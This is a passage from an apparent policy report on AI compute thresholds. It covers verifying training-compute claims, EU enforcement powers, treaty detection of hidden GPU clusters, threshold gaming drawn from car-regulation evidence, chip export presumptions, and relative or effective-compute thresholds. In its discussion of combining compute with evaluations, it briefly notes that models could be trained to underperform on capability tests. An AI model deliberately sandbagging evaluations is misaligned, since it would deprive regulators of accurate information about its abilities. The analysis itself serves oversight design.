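A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would narrow that gap. H100s already have counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can be manipulated through the chip's firmware. One proposed design would put up to 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, taking up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Nobody has a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that getting such mechanisms into enough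 chips would take another four years, so they would be in place by 2032 at the earliest.

With reliable logs, inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a developer used 10% of its chips for an undeclared run, checking 30 chips at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it used 1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. The number of checks needed hardly changes with the size of the cluster, so inspectors would check a smaller share of the chips at larger sites.

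### Declared and undeclared runs in the EU

The study for the European Commission's research centre looks separately at developers who report too little compute and those who don't report a run at all.

Erben and colleagues think regulators could easily check a declared run by comparing several estimates of its compute, one from the hardware, one from the model's size and perhaps a third from the energy used. They would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 might well pass. The comparison also can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies all the inputs and can make them agree. Data from cloud providers would be more independent, unless the provider is the developer itself or a close partner.

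To find undeclared runs, a regulator first has to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest identity checks on large cloud customers and a map of big clusters, drawn from company announcements, chip sellers' records and, as a last resort, satellite images. Jurisdiction is a serious obstacle, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They therefore raise the possibility of a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data to prove compliance.

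Whistleblower protection may be the most useful check available now. An engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how large it was, wherever the data centre is, and could expose a false compute figure or a hidden run. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has launched a whistleblower tool.

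### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand the technical documentation developers must keep, which covers training compute, training time and energy use. It can therefore ask about a model just under the threshold, even though the developer never had to notify anyone. According to its *Article 91* page, the Commission can also request any other information it needs to assess compliance, and must state in each request the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

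The Commission can also examine the model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. An expert could count the parameters exactly from the weights. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model trained on, so the Commission would still need the developer's training logs to work out the compute.

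EU legislators added inspection powers this summer. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), these powers apply to AI systems that the Commission supervises directly, such as those built into very large online platforms or those built on a model from the same company. It is unclear whether officials could use such an inspection to check how much compute went into the underlying model.

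PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. This later date probably applies to nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP.

There is no public sign that the Commission has used its powers to check a compute figure. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators, monitoring of model use, and copyright. Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents, according to Uuk. Officials may have raised compute in private, since the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. But in November several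 civil-society groups were still urging the EU to develop the ability to verify developers' claims about compute use.

Staffing is part of the problem. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What a treaty would have to verify

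Some proposed international agreements would ban training runs above a certain size, and their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the four proposals that give figures. Here they are, with hardware limits converted to H100s at 16 bits:

| Proposal | Training ban, FLOP | Training under licence or monitoring, FLOP | Hardware ban | Hardware under licence or monitoring |
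|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Scher and colleagues would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Their hardware limit is 16 H100s, which is only two ordinary servers. At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the 10^22 monitoring threshold in 18 days but take five years to reach the 10^24 ban on training.

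A lower ban is harder to enforce because a smaller cluster can break it. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster would need at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, and what someone outside might notice:

| Hidden cluster | Power | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 293 days | 8 years | 800 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
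| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 293 days | 80 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 293 days | A very large industrial site |

To break a 10^27 ban within a year, a country would need a cluster like the one in the last row, while a container of chips could break a 10^24 ban in the same time. There are also far more places to hide a small cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Outside the industry, millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as 100 H100s.

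The chips needed for a small cluster could also go missing more easily than those needed for a large one. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, or 62,500 clusters of 16.

The paper concludes that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. The satellite evidence for this comes from one small test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. A government trying to hide a site could generate its own power and disguise the cooling, and the paper doesn't rule out hidden clusters of up to 100,000 H100s.

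### A precise number or a visible one?

Regulators often have to choose between a precise number they can't verify and a crude one anyone can see. A developer's report of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP describes the training run closely, provided the developer is honest. An outsider can estimate from a satellite image that a data centre uses about 10 MW, but a weather service could use as much power as an AI company. The negotiators of New START accepted a crude number when they counted each bomber as one warhead. The dispute over Soviet tests showed that a signal everyone can record may still mislead people for years if nobody has calibrated it.

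For a reporting duty, the precise number is better even if officials can rarely check it. A company that lies about a large run has to trust every employee who knows the truth to keep quiet. It also risks a fine that, by Christoph's estimate, could exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while complying costs far less. Counting megawatts instead would put the same duty on hospitals, banks and weather services.

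A visible threshold is more useful between rival governments. A state that orders a secret training run need not fear a fine, and it can keep its engineers quiet more easily than a company can. Its rivals will probably trust a limit only to the extent that they can detect breaches, which favours a high threshold that satellites can help to police. But a high threshold permits much more powerful models, and supporters of a low one can argue that it doesn't have to prevent every breach. If someone breaks a 10^24 ban using a few hidden containers of chips, the resulting models will still have had about a thousandth of the training compute that a 10^27 ban would allow.

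## Which rule designs make a count harder to game?

Even if inspectors could verify every count, a developer could still lawfully stop just below the threshold. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much changes at the threshold. Economists have measured this effect for cars, where the records are far better than for AI models.

### Clustering at a sharp line

The United States taxes new cars with poor fuel economy in steps. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon is exempt, while one rated at 22.4 costs its maker $1,000. Over 150,000 miles the second car burns only about 30 gallons more, so the jump in tax is out of proportion to the extra fuel. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that car makers adjusted their ratings to land just on the lower-tax side of these steps. It found the same with fuel-economy labels, which show whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can round up to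 a better figure.

Japan gave heavier cars an easier fuel-economy target, also in steps. From 2001 to 2008, the target for a car just under 1,520 kilograms was 13 kilometres per litre, and for a car of 1,520 kilograms it was 10.5. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted the car versions on sale into 10-kilogram groups. They fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps and compared it with the number of cars at each step:

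| Weight step, kg | Target below and above the step, km per litre | Cars at the step, compared with the smooth curve | Average weight added, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16 | 2.4 times as many | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16 and 13 | 2.5 times | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 |

Ito and Sallee estimate that car makers made 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. This may be too low, because the calculation assumes that no car moved up by more than one step. When the government changed the steps in 2009, the clusters moved to the new ones, which is hard to explain by anything but the rule. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the rule's purpose, and are more dangerous to other road users. Ito and Sallee put the damage at around $1 billion a year.

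AI developers can hit a compute target at least as precisely as car makers can hit theirs, because developers choose how many tokens to train on. Published compute estimates are too rough to show whether training runs cluster near such a target.

### Would gradual duties help?

Suppose a developer must spend $2 million on evaluations and reports once a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 could cut it by 10% and save the $2 million. The model's prediction error would rise by only about 1.6%, according to the formula behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 14.4% figure. If the cost instead rose steadily from nothing at 5 × 10^24 to $2 million at 1.5 × 10^25, the same cut would save $220,000.

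A gradual schedule is easier to write for a tax than for a legal duty. A developer can't partly notify a regulator, although the regulator could require fewer tests of smaller models. Adding steps doesn't remove the clustering either. Japan's 2009 steps were mostly 120 kilograms wide instead of 250, and cars still clustered at them.

Requirements that rise gradually with compute would remove the clusters just below a threshold, but not the incentive to lower the count. Since 2012 the United States has set fuel-economy targets that fall continuously as cars get larger, and Ito and Sallee's theory predicts that makers will still enlarge their cars somewhat. Gradual requirements also make the exact count matter for every run, whereas with a single threshold at 10^25 FLOP, nobody needs to know whether a run took 5 or 6 × 10^25.

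A simpler design would add a small duty at a lower threshold. The European Commission doesn't automatically learn of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the main threshold of 10^25. If developers had to file a one-page notice from 5 × 10^24 FLOP upwards, officials could see who was just below the main threshold, and few developers would shrink a model to avoid filing so short a notice.

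### Several measures at once

A second measure makes gaming harder only if exceeding the limit on either measure is enough to trigger the rule. The first chip rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia avoided it by reducing the measure that was easier to lower.

Lawmakers still tend to join tests with "and" because they want to spare small firms. California's vetoed 2024 bill, as Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. At Clark's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the cost test would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing had then halved, that threshold would have doubled without any vote.

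The worst way to combine two measures is to let one loosen the requirement on the other. In Japan, a car could meet its target by burning less fuel or by weighing more. The EU's one-third rule for modified models has the same flaw, because a higher estimate of the original model's compute lets another company add more.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) raises the possibility of combining compute with evaluation results. This could catch a small model with dangerous abilities. But if a high test score alone triggers the rule, every developer has to run the tests to find out whether it is covered, and can train its model to do badly on them.

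Extra measures also cover harmless products, as the density limit did with Nvidia's L4, and each one needs its own counting convention. Ito and Sallee's theory suggests that a rule distorts products more when producers can easily alter the characteristic it depends on, so regulators should add measures of characteristics that are expensive to change. Die area is a fairly good choice, as the H20's large and mostly underused die showed.

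### Presuming that a chip needs a licence

A foundry makes chips that other companies design, and it may not know what a chip is for. In 2024, analysts found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. If a logic chip comes from an advanced production process, the foundry must presume that it is a data-centre chip in the most restricted class, 3A090.a. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, involving approved designers, authorised designers and approved packaging companies. Designers and packaging companies must apply to a government committee for approval.

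Under the 2025 rule, a packaging company could clear a chip by confirming that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor has about 20 billion and an H100 has 80 billion. The foundry can estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches the limit. Like the attributed warhead counts in START I, this count doesn't depend on what the owner says is inside.

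The main benefit of the presumption is that designers no longer gain by concealing a chip's speed. Concealment may let a designer escape an ordinary threshold, but a designer who won't provide evidence under the presumption loses access to the foundry.

Designers can respond by disguising who they are. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade-press report, says that the US government cut back the packaging route in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through shell companies in third countries. The rule left designers in places that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining routes depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The authorities therefore have to trace ownership as well as count transistors.

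The best objection is that most advanced chips have nothing to do with large AI models. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that foundries could no longer rely on their customers' specifications, and that the rule threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Some of these chips use production processes that are a decade old. A presumption this broad is justified only if honest designers can rebut it quickly.

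### Naming a model, a chip or a country

A rule can also let officials regulate a model whatever its compute count. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on criteria that include its size, benchmark performance and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore can't be sure of avoiding designation.

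The US government used a similar power when it restricted the H20 by letter. The November 2026 rule extends the idea to countries by letting the Commerce Secretary add to the five it singles out for chip licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a worse status under the export rules.

Designating models by name leaves evaders no fixed number to design around, but officials have to know about a model before they can name it. It also shifts companies' efforts from engineering to lobbying. Nvidia couldn't escape the H20 letter by redesigning the chip, yet within three months the administration had promised to let shipments resume.

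### Lines that move with the largest run

Fixed thresholds catch more models each year as computing gets cheaper. Officials once dealt with this by repeatedly raising the limits on computers, often after manufacturers asked them to. A relative threshold would move automatically.

In their forecast for GovAI, Kumar and Manning give an example of a relative threshold. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would identify the largest training run so far. The rule would cover any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

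Their forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold each year. They assume developers will use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release, and will divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. The relative threshold would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year.

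Those two figures aren't comparable, because the first is a running total and the second counts only new models. This table puts them on the same basis, using the medians:

| Year | Total above 10^25 at year-end | New that year | New that year within a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 15 |

Over the four years, the fixed line would catch about 142 new models and the relative one about 60. That reduction is large, but far smaller than the drop from 165 to 15 that a quick reading suggests. The ranges are also wide: the relative threshold could catch anywhere from 7 to 35 models in 2028. Kumar and Manning checked their method by predicting the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. This is a weak test because they built the method using data from the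 same years.

A relative threshold gives the leading developer influence over everyone's obligations. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and the leader has trained one model with 10^27 FLOP and another with 1.1 × 10^26. The threshold is then 10^26, so both models are covered. If the leader reports the larger run as 1.2 × 10^27, which would be within the EU's 30% margin, the threshold rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and no longer covers the smaller model or any rivals' models between the old and new thresholds. If the leader instead keeps its largest run secret, the threshold stays too low and covers more of its competitors' models.

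A more basic objection to a relative threshold, which also applies to raising the EU's, is that a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but only by exempting increasingly capable models.

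### Adjusting for better algorithms

"Effective compute" corrects the count for algorithmic progress. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, a run that uses it counts double. Similarly, an early draft of California's vetoed bill covered models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The final version dropped this test.

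Adjusting for algorithmic progress addresses the main weakness of counting operations, but nobody agrees on how large the adjustment should be. By the estimates cited earlier, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Over three years that is a factor of 8 to 216, so a run of 10^24 FLOP could count as 8 × 10^24 or as 2.2 × 10^26. The first is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the second is more than 20 times the threshold, so a developer would naturally argue for the first.

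Pistillo and Villalobos propose corrections for particular techniques, such as a factor of up to ten for reusing an older model. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure these savings. Many techniques are also trade secrets, so the regulator would have to ask the developer how efficient its own methods are. Using benchmark scores instead would bring back the problem of models deliberately underperforming.

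A regulator could avoid these disputes by applying one factor to everybody, which amounts to lowering the threshold each year. At the nine-month doubling rate cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 6 × 10^23 in three years. A relative threshold that also started at 10^25 would rise by a factor of 64 to 125 if the largest runs kept growing by four to five times a year, leaving the two at least a thousandfold apart. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to watch the leaders or every model above a certain level of ability before they choose how the threshold should move.

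### Counting the company

Some of these arguments disappear if a rule covers developers based on their own size instead of the size of each model. A covered company would gain nothing by distilling a model or moving compute into an excluded stage of training. California's $500 million revenue test already works partly this way.

Revenue is hard to understate because auditors check it and companies usually want investors to see a high figure. But it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a large model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain with enormous revenue may train no models.

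Research spending is closer to the activity that regulators care about, but accountants have more freedom in measuring it. A company that buys $5 billion worth of chips might spread the cost over five years, record $1 billion a year, and assign part of that to serving customers instead of research. A threshold for AI research alone would need rules for dividing chip and salary costs between AI and other work. Research tax credits would help a little, because they give companies a reason to report more research spending.

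Firms respond to thresholds on their own size, although the evidence is mixed. Ito and Sallee cite a study that found livestock farms shrank to stay under a US regulatory limit. They also cite suggestive evidence that companies shrank to avoid the Sarbanes–Oxley financial rules. Another study looked at clean-air rules that exempt small firms. It found that companies moved to unregulated counties, but did not find that they manipulated their size.

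Company thresholds also need an aggregation rule for subsidiaries, joint ventures and firms that rent out their staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says training compute may still be the best measure based on development costs, because the others are hard to calibrate across developers.

### Predictability or discretion?

Companies commit money long before a rule applies to them. A chip takes years to design, and a data-centre owner may borrow for a decade. A published number lets them plan, even if it also shows them how far they can go before the rule applies. Uncertainty can itself do harm. Morales wrote that TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days of the November rule. Morrison Foerster notes that 18 months passed between the announcement that BIS would drop the AI Diffusion Rule and its formal repeal, and that companies didn't know during that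 time which parts of it still reflected valid guidance.

Discretion does the least harm when mistakes are easy to reverse, so the European Commission's power to designate models is easier to defend than the US government's power to block chips. If the Commission wrongly designates a model, the developer pays for some evaluations and can ask for a reassessment. But a manufacturer may permanently lose a market if the US government wrongly blocks its chip, because customers will have switched to a local supplier.

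If officials need to act against a particular chip, they could use a letter like the one about the H20 as a stopgap and replace it with a published rule by a fixed date. They would also have to give their reasons immediately, so that other companies could judge whether their own products were at risk. A designer who knows the purpose of a restriction but not yet the exact threshold has to leave a safety margin, and would have no reason to leave one if the threshold were published.
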